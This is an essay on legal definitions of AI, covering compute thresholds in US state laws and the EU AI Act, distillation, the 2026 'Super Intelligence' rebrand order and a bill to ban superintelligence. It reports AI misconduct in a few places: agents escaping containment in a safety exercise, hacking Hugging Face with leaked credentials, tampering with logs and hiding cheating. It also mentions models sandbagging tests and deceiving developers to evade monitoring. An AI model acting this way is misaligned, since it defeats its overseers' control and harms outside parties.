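The legal scholar Jonas Schuett thinks that legislators should not use the term "artificial intelligence" to decide what a law covers. In his view, a legal definition should not be over-inclusive, covering cases that the law's purpose gives no reason to regulate, or under-inclusive, missing cases that it should cover. A ban on motorcycles after ten at night, meant to let residents sleep, is over-inclusive because it stops silent electric ones, and under-inclusive because it allows cars with loud exhausts. The 2021 draft was over-inclusive because it covered route planners. If the purpose of the final Act is to protect people like the cleaner, it is under-inclusive.

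Schuett adds four more requirements. People must be able to tell clearly whether a case falls under the definition, understand it without expert knowledge, and apply it with information they normally have. The definition should also remain valid as technology advances. He derives most of the six requirements from higher law. For instance, EU measures may not go further than their purpose requires, and American courts can strike down a statute that is too vague to follow. He then compares definitions of AI with three alternatives. A law could name techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. It could also name uses, such as facial recognition, or capabilities, such as making decisions without human involvement.

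| Does the definition meet the requirement? | "AI" | Techniques | Uses | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

These are Schuett's judgements, which he admits are subjective. They support his claim that "AI" does worst overall, but none of the alternatives avoids under-inclusion. He recommends combining them, as in a law on police use of facial recognition systems that rely on supervised learning (training on labelled examples). Each added condition narrows a law, which reduces over-inclusion but worsens under-inclusion. A police force could avoid that law by buying a system that learned from unlabelled photographs. Legislators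 who worry more about under-inclusion would do better to specify only the use, without the technique.

Schuett rejects the objection that courts can handle "AI" as they handle other vague words. He argues that "AI" is among the vaguest terms, and that leaving it to judges would only transfer the problem to them. The five years of argument over the EU's definition support him on both points. He regarded the "AI" in the 2021 proposal as an "empty shell" because the annexes of techniques and high-risk uses determined what the proposal covered. That description fits the final Act less well, because it has no annex of techniques and its general definition has to separate the neural network from the points table.

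### New York's spreadsheets and the case for a general term

Avoiding the word "AI" does not by itself solve the definition problem. In 2017 New York City's council created a task force to examine the city's use of "automated decision systems", a term that refers to a capability. According to O'Shaughnessy, one city agency argued that the task force's definition might include formulas in spreadsheets. After eighteen months the task force had given up that work and was trying to define which systems needed oversight.

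The agency had a point, since a city has an enormous number of spreadsheets. But a spreadsheet that determines who loses their benefits differs from one that adds up the stationery budget because of its use, not its formula. Under Schuett's approach, the task force could have started by listing the decisions that matter most, such as those about school places, policing and welfare, and then asked which agencies automated any part of them.

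O'Shaughnessy instead wants regulators to begin with a broad scope that includes old statistical methods, and to narrow it only where enforcement would otherwise be impossible or where a harm comes only from complex systems. He points to Britain in 2020, when the pandemic led to the cancellation of school exams and regulators produced grades from teachers' assessments and historical data. Their statistical methods were decades old, and a law restricted to neural networks would not have covered them. Students and parents still raised the same complaints about bias and secrecy that people make about modern AI, and senior officials resigned.

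A list of uses can also miss this kind of harm. Before 2020, few legislators would have thought of an algorithm that replaces an entire country's exams. The best reason to keep a general term is that nobody can list in advance everything that will go wrong. Schuett concedes that definitions of AI are flexible and that some have lasted for decades, while lists of techniques and uses may become outdated. O'Shaughnessy suggests that a legislature could define AI broadly and let agencies, which can act faster, write precise rules for particular problems.

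The AI Act partly follows this plan. The Commission stresses that the vast majority of AI systems will have no duties under the Act, so the wide definition burdens companies less than it seems to. For the same reason, the definition protects nobody from an unforeseen harm until someone adds the harmful use to the list. The Commission can add uses in areas that the list already names, but only for systems that meet the definition. It could not add a points table, even with clear evidence that the table was doing widespread damage. A general term such as "automated decision" would allow it to do so. Schuett cites a rule of this kind in data protection law, which covers automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. That rule can apply to the points table as well as to the neural network if no official takes part in the decision.

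The definition in the 2021 proposal was wide enough to cover general-purpose chatbots, but the proposal contained no duties that suited the models behind them. It sorted systems by their intended use, and a program that writes poems, computer code and legal letters has no single use. Lawmakers had to add a chapter for general-purpose models, and they used the amount of computation in training as a sign of which ones needed the strictest rules.

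## Computing thresholds that mark out the most capable models

Lawmakers who want to prevent a catastrophe would ideally regulate the models that could cause one. But nobody can tell for certain which models those are until developers have trained and tested them, and there is no agreed way to measure a model's intelligence or find out what goals it has. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have therefore set thresholds for the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Developers have to estimate this number before training begins, because it determines how many chips they need and for how long.

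Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point to other advantages of computing thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. Outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check how much computation was used without seeing the developer's trade secrets. Computation also costs money, so a threshold puts the burden on developers who can afford it. They consider training computation the best measure available before release, though an imperfect one.

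### The laws and their thresholds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers any "foundation model" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. This excludes a weather simulator, however much computation it uses. Every developer of a covered model must publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.

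New York's RAISE Act originally applied only if the computation had also cost more than $100 million, and it covered some models derived from larger ones. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording (Center for Data Innovation, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*). Illinois's governor signed a similar law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

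President Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that hindered a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The states went ahead with their laws anyway, and a bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives would put the same 10²⁶ definition into federal law.

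The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission and lets it argue that its model is an exception. Unless the Commission agrees, the developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

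| | Threshold | Can the developer contest it? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | No | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act | 10²⁵ | Yes | In force, with fines since 2 August 2026 |

The penalties differ too. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue. EU fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

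### Counting the operations

The standard estimate of training computation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To predict the next token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a total, which is two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹² × 15 × 10¹² = 9 × 10²⁵ operations. This is nine times the EU's threshold, but 10 per cent below the American one.

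An outsider can check the figure by estimating how much hardware the training would need. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at about 990 trillion operations a second, of which training uses between 20 and 60 per cent. At 40 per cent, one chip performs about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so the model would need about 26,000 chips. At Epoch's prices, these would cost $0.6–1.3 billion to buy. A developer would find it hard to hide an order that large from its supplier.

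The American laws also count any later training the developer gives the model. If the developer uses just over 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, about a ninth of the original total, the model crosses the American threshold as well.

The number of parameters entered in the formula should include only those the model uses for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the correct estimate is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the EU's threshold. Counting all the parameters would give about 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly put the model well above the threshold.

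### Capable models below the thresholds

A developer can also get a capable model with relatively little computation by distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". Suppose the model with 1 trillion parameters generates 2 trillion tokens of explanations, worked solutions and computer code, and a developer trains a student with 20 billion parameters on them. Generating each token takes only two operations per teacher parameter, because the teacher's parameters don't change.

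| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × 10¹² × 15 × 10¹² | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| Writing the text | 2 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹² | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Training the student | 6 × 2 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹² | 2.4 × 10²³ |

Training the student uses about a fortieth of the EU's threshold and a four-hundredth of the American one. Even if a regulator added the computation used to write the text, the total would be less than half the EU's threshold.

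The student can keep much of the teacher's ability because it learns from clear, worked answers instead of a huge mass of uneven text. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained an existing model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, a reasoning model built on V3. The smaller model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. Small models have less room to store rare facts, so a mathematics competition probably overstates how much ability carries over in general.

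The clause that New York dropped was meant for such cases. California counts later training only when a developer applies it to "a preceding foundation model", which doesn't seem to describe a new student trained on another model's answers. In the EU, Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that smaller variants of a general-purpose model still count as general-purpose models, but that status alone mainly brings duties on documentation and copyright. The stricter duties would apply only if somebody showed that the student matches the most advanced models, or if the Commission designated it.

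None of these laws counts the computation a finished model uses to answer questions, although this can make the model considerably more capable. Suppose the student solves a hard programming problem in one attempt out of ten, and an automatic test shows whether a solution works. In 50 independent attempts, it will find a working solution 99.5 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, all 50 use 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, about a twelve-millionth of the computation used to train the student. Real attempts often share the same misunderstanding, so the gain would be smaller, but the model's legal status would not depend on the number of attempts. Erben and colleagues cite both this use of computation and training on text written by other models as reasons why the link between training computation and capability has weakened.

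### How many models will cross them

The Biden administration chose 10²⁶ for an executive order in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. According to Epoch AI, the first to do so was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch projected in May 2025 that there would be about 10 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2026 and 80 by 2028. Its scenarios differ in how much companies invest and how many of them compete at the top:

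| Notable models above 10²⁶ | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch counts training runs that start from scratch, so it treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as a single model. A law that counted every substantially modified version separately would cover more models.

The EU will probably have to deal with large numbers sooner. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. At that size, there would be roughly three to eight models per staff member. The AI Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when technology makes this necessary. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers'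 outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The July 2026 text of the Act still has the original figure.

The growing numbers are a reason to raise the threshold, but better training methods are a reason to lower it. Epoch cites estimates that developers need between 1.8 and 5.3 times less computation each year to reach the same capability. After three years, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ at the slower rate and 6.7 × 10²³ at the faster one. A single number can't serve every purpose, because the threshold should rise if it is meant to identify the most advanced models and fall if it is meant to identify every model that could help somebody make a biological weapon. SB 53 deals mainly with the most advanced models, though the legislature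 acknowledges in the bill's findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too and need another law.

Erben and colleagues recommend using computation only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A threshold that moved with the largest training run could do this. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. However, a developer might not know beforehand whether the law would apply, because that would depend on its rivals' secret plans. A model could also drop out of the class because others had overtaken it, even though it was no less dangerous than before.

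California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature. It must consider whether developers can apply a definition before training and whether outsiders can verify the result, both of which favour a fixed number.

### Defining the class by capability

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, proposed a different solution in August 2026. It wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write a definition based on the capabilities that matter for catastrophic risk and to update it regularly. The think tank argues that the current thresholds have no strong technical basis and that equally capable models can fall under different rules.

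Such a definition might cover any model that can guide a biology student through work that used to require an expert, or break into a well-defended network without help. It would reduce under-inclusion by covering a distilled model that had these abilities, and over-inclusion by leaving out an inefficiently trained model that had used 10²⁶ operations without acquiring them.

Classifying models by tested capability is difficult in practice. A developer has to build a model before anyone can test it, and by then its own staff may be using it or a thief may have copied it. Recital 111 of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, acknowledges that a model's full range of capabilities may become clearer only after release. Testers can miss an ability that a better prompt or an extra tool would have revealed, and a model that recognised a test might deliberately do badly. An agency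 also can't run expensive tests on every new model, so it would still need a cheaper way to choose which ones to test.

This is the best argument for keeping thresholds as a first filter. The strongest objection is that nobody examines the models the filter excludes. A distilled model could go unnoticed because its developer had no duty to report it. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring developers to declare when they have trained a model on the outputs of a model above the threshold, which would restore part of what New York dropped.

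The EU already combines the two approaches. The legal test is capability, but developers must notify the Commission of models trained with a high number of operations, and the Commission can also designate capable models that fall below that number. It is uncertain whether it will use this power. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported in February that the Commission had given low priority to the rules on designation. The Commission's research centre has also studied "reach", or how widely a model is used. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* notes that this measure could bring in more developers and require regulators to become experts in harms such as bias and misinformation. Reach is a sensible measure for harms that grow with the number of users, but it works poorly for weapons because a single user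 may be enough to cause the harm.

Computation is worth keeping as a filter as long as nobody treats a low figure as proof of safety. That mistake is a greater danger under the state laws than under the EU's, because the state laws give officials no power to add a model below the threshold.

### Why the developer's revenue matters

SB 53's strictest duties depend on a developer's revenue as well as the number of operations used in training. Suppose an established company and a start-up train identical models with 2 × 10²⁶ operations each. The established company has revenue of $600 million a year, while the start-up has raised billions of dollars from investors but has no revenue yet. Both must publish basic facts about their models, report critical incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk. Only the established company must also publish a safety framework and tell the state about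 the risks of using its model internally. The law's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the start-up would not risk a fine under SB 53 if it failed to report an incident.

The revenue test is meant to spare smaller companies "behind the frontier", but the start-up in this example is small only in revenue. Its model is as capable as its rival's, and anyone who stole it would gain the same capabilities. A company can't stay below the revenue threshold by moving its research into a subsidiary with no income, however, because the law counts the combined revenue of all companies under common control.

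California's law therefore partly regulates an organisation. The company's framework must describe how it governs itself and decides whether to release a model, and large developers must give staff an anonymous way to report dangers. But the law doesn't treat the company as an AI. A supermarket chain with revenue of $50 billion has no duties under SB 53 unless it trains a frontier model, and the law counts a catastrophe only if such a model is involved. It addresses a danger from a technical system by placing duties and fines on the company, which can make promises and pay. Even a legislator who accepted List's argument that companies are agents could write such a law without calling them AI.

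### Computation and the argument for AI risk

A frontier model is AI under both the narrow and the broad definition. SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations excludes companies and markets in practice, because nobody trains them with that much computation. The law describes an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system", which is slightly looser than the EU's wording, and without the threshold somebody might argue that it covers companies, since people engineer them too.

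The threshold is a proxy for only one of the five premises, capability. The requirement that a foundation model be general covers the "many domains" part of that premise, and the number of operations is a rough guide to how well the model performs in those domains. The number contains no information about goal pursuit, mismatch or self-protection. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have the same legal status whether it reliably accepted correction or had learned to hide its mistakes from its trainers.

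SB 53 addresses some of the other premises in its duties rather than its threshold. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" and causing mass casualties or enormous damage. Its critical incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. These provisions are closer to the usual argument for AI risk than the threshold is, but they depend on the developer noticing the deception.

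Measuring training computation early can make outside checks more likely to work in time, although it doesn't directly show whether they will work. The EU requires developers to give notice within two weeks of learning that a model *will* cross the threshold, which can be before training ends, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). California requires no similar notice before release, and its basic report is due only when the developer makes the model available to others. A company that kept a dangerous model for its own use might never have to publish that report. A large enough company would still have to send the state summaries of any assessments it had made of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

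## The word "superintelligence" in US orders and bills of 2026

Computing thresholds let a legislature regulate the most capable models without defining intelligence. In September 2026, a US bill and an executive order instead used the term "superintelligence", with very different meanings. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban "artificial superintelligence". Six days later, President Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order that directs federal agencies to call all artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", or SI.

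Writers on AI risk had used the word for years, and Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described Trump's new name as an existing term of art. In Bostrom's sense, a superintelligence far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Even the best models of 2026 do not meet that standard, since they still fail more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

### How the government renamed AI

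*Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the idea of renaming AI back to July 2025, when Trump complained that the technology was "not artificial, it's genius". He tried out "supreme intelligence" that December, and on 19 September 2026 he asked his social media followers to choose between "superior", "extreme" and "supreme". Three days later he announced "Super Intelligence" at the United Nations. According to *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026), he explained that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake".

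The order gives a different reason, which Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes. According to the order, today's frontier systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use, and they amplify human ingenuity as well as imitating parts of it. The historical claim is doubtful because the Dartmouth proposal already covered creativity and self-improvement, so much of what the best models now do is what McCarthy and his colleagues hoped for. Some of the experts in Terrill (2026), *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, call the new term more aspirational than accurate.

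Trump's complaint about "artificial" has more merit. The word can mean fake, as in artificial flowers, or real but man-made, as in artificial light, and "artificial intelligence" does not make clear which is meant. A name without this ambiguity would be an improvement, but "super" replaces a doubt about whether the intelligence is real with a claim about how much of it there is.

### The same definition under a new name

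The order uses "Super Intelligence" to mean the technologies that a federal statute, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), already calls artificial intelligence. An ordinary recommendation program can meet the statute's definition, which is reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*. Suppose a federal agency has a program that suggests training courses to its staff. Of the 200 employees who took a spreadsheet course, 80 went on to take statistics, 30 budgeting and 10 first aid. When the next employee finishes the spreadsheet course, the program suggests statistics first, because 40 per cent of earlier students chose it.

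| Element of the statute | The course program |
|---|---|
| Machine-based | Yes |
| Works towards objectives that people define | Yes, to suggest courses that staff will want |
| Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | Yes, it recommends |
| Influences real or virtual environments | Yes, it changes what staff see on their screens |
| Uses inputs from people and machines to perceive its environment | Yes, it reads enrolment records |
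| Turns what it perceives into a model automatically | Yes, it calculates the percentages |
| Uses the model to formulate options | Yes, it ranks the courses |

A clerk with the enrolment records could do the course program's work in an afternoon, but in the federal government's official vocabulary the program is now Super Intelligence. The order did not change the term's extension, the set of things it applies to. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, reads the order the same way and advises that federal law covers the same technologies as before unless Congress amends the statutes. The order's stated reason describes frontier systems, but the definition also includes the course program, so the reason fits only a small part of what the order renames.

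The definition fits the course program better than it fits some frontier systems. Its list of outputs leaves out text and pictures, and O'Shaughnessy noticed the same gap in the OECD's similarly worded 2019 definition. Lawyers can answer that a language model works by predicting the next word, so its output counts as a prediction. The statute also refers to "human-defined objectives", a phrase the EU dropped from its definition. A system that acquired an objective nobody gave it would probably still qualify, because it could also work on objectives that people set.

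These gaps may not last. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term. That period ended on 28 November, but on 6 December Giella still gave the old statutory wording as the meaning of Super Intelligence. Kratsios therefore does not seem to have published a replacement, though a draft may be circulating inside the government.

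The new definition could change what the law covers. Wiley expects it to affect the CHIPS and Science Act and the statutes that authorise federal research on AI and work on technical standards. If Kratsios copies the old definition, Congress would only be replacing one label with another. If he limits the new term to frontier systems, to match the reasons given in the order, and Congress puts it into the research statutes, a laboratory's use of simple machine learning to study groundwater might no longer be covered.

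### Agencies, California and Congress

The order covers new letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term. Hendrix quotes a clause under which the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the terms "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in such settings. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the State Department extended the rule to emails, speeches and job titles but left legal language and historical records unchanged.

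Agencies have mostly complied, but not consistently. Giella found that the State Department's page on Pax Silica, an AI supply chain agreement, calls it a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance Super Intelligence in science, but half of the 12 Office of Science projects it listed have "AI" in their names. In October Trump called anyone who used the old term "the enemy", but the White House was still using it then, according to Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026).

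California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a contrary order on 30 September. State agencies will keep using "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology" used by the federal government. A company that sells the course program to both governments may therefore have to call it SI in its federal bid and AI in its California bid. Wiley warns that federal terms could diverge from those in state laws, industry standards and companies' own compliance rules. An auditor who searches federal reports for "artificial intelligence", for example, will miss many written after September 2026.

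Representative Ted Lieu of California objects for a different reason. In early December he promised that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model that has reached or is close to "the high bar of super intelligence", and not for artificial intelligence in general. Lieu wants to keep a word for systems that differ from the course program, but that is difficult once the government uses the same word for both. Spelling doesn't do much to distinguish the two uses. Trump writes two capitalised words and the industry usually writes one, but nobody can hear the difference in a speech, and both Roll Call and Newsweek have printed Trump's term as "superintelligence".

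### The bill to ban superintelligence

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, uses the word for something much more powerful. It gives two definitions, and a system needs to meet only one. The first covers an AI system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

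The early wording was very broad, because the leading models of 2026 arguably already match people across a broad range of tasks. The text the sponsors introduced on 23 September seems narrower. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes it as covering a system that *beats* human cognitive performance in *most* domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

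The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The bill would also pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, the same figure as in the EU's AI Act, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Companies that broke the law could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

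The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include a system's ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Casar described the bill as banning systems that have these characteristics, but Stan reports that the sponsors' summary treats self-modification as a warning sign. The difference matters because systems with some of these characteristics already exist. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. A poker program that bluffs also deceives people, and a spam filter that retrains itself every night modifies its own functions. The characteristics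 are useful as warning signs, but the wording would need to be much tighter to justify a ban.

Lists of features have failed in other laws. The 1994 US ban on assault weapons identified many rifles by features such as bayonet mounts, and manufacturers went on selling very similar rifles without them. The precursor list is less vulnerable to this because most of its items are dangerous in themselves, so a developer who removed a model's ability to help design a biological weapon would be removing a danger the law is meant to address.

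Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of September 2026.

### Applying the definition in time

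Before anyone can apply the definition based on performance, somebody has to decide which people the system must beat and how to count domains. Suppose a regulator tests a model in ten fields of work, one of which is mathematics:

| Whom the model has to beat | Fields in which it does better | Most fields? |
|---|---|---|
| A typical adult | 9 of 10 | Yes |
| A typical professional in the field | 4 of 10 | No |
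| The best expert in the field | 1 of 10 | No |
| A typical professional, with mathematics split into five branches | 8 of 14 | Yes |

The model is the same in every row. It becomes a superintelligence in the last row because it beats mathematicians in all five branches, each of which now counts as a field. The bill could settle this by naming the fields and the comparison group, or by requiring the new department to do so. If the bill compared systems with the best experts and required superiority in nearly every field, its definition would be close to Bostrom's. A definition based on typical adults would probably cover several products already on the market.

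The bill would prohibit developing a superintelligence as well as deploying one, so a company would need to know beforehand whether its next model would qualify, and no test could establish that. The company could test the model periodically during training and stop if it came close to qualifying, but a model that passed might still qualify later, when somebody connected it to better tools. The summary's phrase about systems that someone could "easily" modify is meant to cover such cases, but a judge would have to decide what counts as easy.

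The bill's other provisions reduce this problem, because a regulator could apply some of them much earlier:

| Provision | When a regulator could apply it |
|---|---|
| Pause at 10²⁵ operations | Before training, from the developer's plans |
| Precursor characteristics | During training and afterwards, by testing |
| Beats people in most domains | After training, once someone has chosen the domains and the people |
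| Able to destroy or disempower humanity | Only by inference from other abilities |

Companies would have to submit plans to the department before development and get its final approval before release. Officials could therefore stop many projects without deciding whether the result would be a superintelligence. The word would matter most after the pause, when a company with a charter asked to build something more capable and the department had to decide whether the permanent ban applied. The department could still miss a small model trained on a larger one's answers, as can happen under any computing threshold.

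### Whether the definition assumes the danger

The definition based on destroying humanity makes danger part of what "superintelligence" means, just as "scary AI" is scary by definition, so the definition is not evidence that advanced AI is dangerous.

In a ban, however, this is not necessarily a fault. A law can define explosives by their ability to explode, and a court then decides whether a particular substance has that ability. Under the bill, prosecutors would have to show that a particular system could destroy or disempower humanity. They couldn't test this directly, so they would have to argue from other evidence, for instance that the system had designed a working pathogen, broken into a laboratory's network and copied itself to computers its developer didn't control.

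Whether a model counts as a superintelligence would also depend on things outside it. Suppose a model could start a lethal pandemic because some companies will make any DNA sequence a customer orders. If all of them began screening orders, the model might lose that ability, and it would then stop being a superintelligence even though its code hadn't changed. So a regulator would have to assess the world's defences as well as the model.

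The bill's two definitions include different premises of the argument for AI risk. One covers systems that outperform people in most domains, which meets the premise about capability but leaves open what the system pursues and whether anybody could stop it. The other covers systems that can disempower humanity, which implies both that the system is capable and that outside checks are too weak to stop it. Neither definition requires the system to have a goal of its own, pursue anything people don't want, or resist correction. The bill would therefore ban even a perfectly obedient superintelligence. Its sponsors can defend this because an obedient system could still carry out a tyrant's orders, and because nobody yet has a reliable way to verify obedience in a system much more capable than its testers.

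The order's definition includes none of the five premises, and the order creates no duty to make anything safer. The order's and the bill's definitions of "superintelligence" both fall under the narrow definition of AI, since they cover only technical systems. A nuclear-armed government may already be able to destroy humanity, but it does not meet either definition. Someone who uses the broad definition of AI might find this arbitrary, though no one is proposing a ban on governments, and arms control treaties deal with their weapons directly.

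### "Congress should ban superintelligence"

Someone who says this sentence aloud could mean either a ban on what the order calls Super Intelligence or a ban on what the bill calls superintelligence:

| | Order's meaning | Bill's meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The course program | Prohibited | Allowed |
| A chess program that learned from its own games | Prohibited | Allowed, since it beats people only at chess |
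| A program that only designs viruses | Prohibited | Not a superintelligence, but it has a precursor characteristic |
| A leading general-purpose model of December 2026 | Prohibited | Depends on whom it has to beat |
| A system that outperforms the best experts in nearly every field | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| A supermarket chain | Allowed | Allowed |

If the word has the order's meaning, the sentence is a proposal to abolish spam filters, fraud detection and most weather apps that learn from data, which hardly anyone wants. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI systems and said he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. If the word has the bill's meaning, the proposal would affect almost no current software.

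An opponent of the ban can argue that Super Intelligence has filtered federal workers' email for years without harming anyone. That is true in the order's sense of the word, but irrelevant to a ban that uses the bill's sense. A supporter can make the opposite mistake and argue that the government must restrict the course program because it has officially declared the program superintelligent. Both arguments use a fact about one kind of system to draw a conclusion about another, as in the noncentral fallacy. Both fail if the speakers follow Chalmers's remedy and replace the word with a description, such as "software that makes recommendations" or "a system that beats professionals in most fields".

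### How much the name matters

The renaming arguably matters very little. The statute is the same, so nobody has gained or lost a legal right, and readers may learn to treat "SI" as a synonym for "AI" within a few months. On 13 November, with every flight in the United States grounded, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might be responsible. Hendrix recounts that Mullin first corrected him, saying "We call it 'SI' around here", and then replied that he couldn't rule anything out. The correction gave no information about the cause, but it didn't prevent anyone from looking for it.

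Sinha (2026) disagrees, arguing in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that the terms people use for computer systems distort how they understand them, misdirect public concern and derail policy. One example is "hallucination", the usual word for a false statement by a language model. The word suggests a mind that normally perceives the truth but has lapsed, whereas Sinha holds that a model produces true and false statements by the same operation. He also objects to reports that agents "broke out" or went "rogue" in the Hugging Face incident, because such language suggests a character with motives.

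Sinha's examples show how a word can mislead, but a plainer word doesn't always make the facts less worrying. In his own description of the incident, agents got past internal barriers, used leaked credentials to reach another company's servers and tampered with the logs. A regulator who read only that description would still want to know how to prevent it from happening again. The point about hallucination is limited too. A person's true and false beliefs come from the same kind of process in the brain, so a shared process doesn't show that a system has no representation of what is true.

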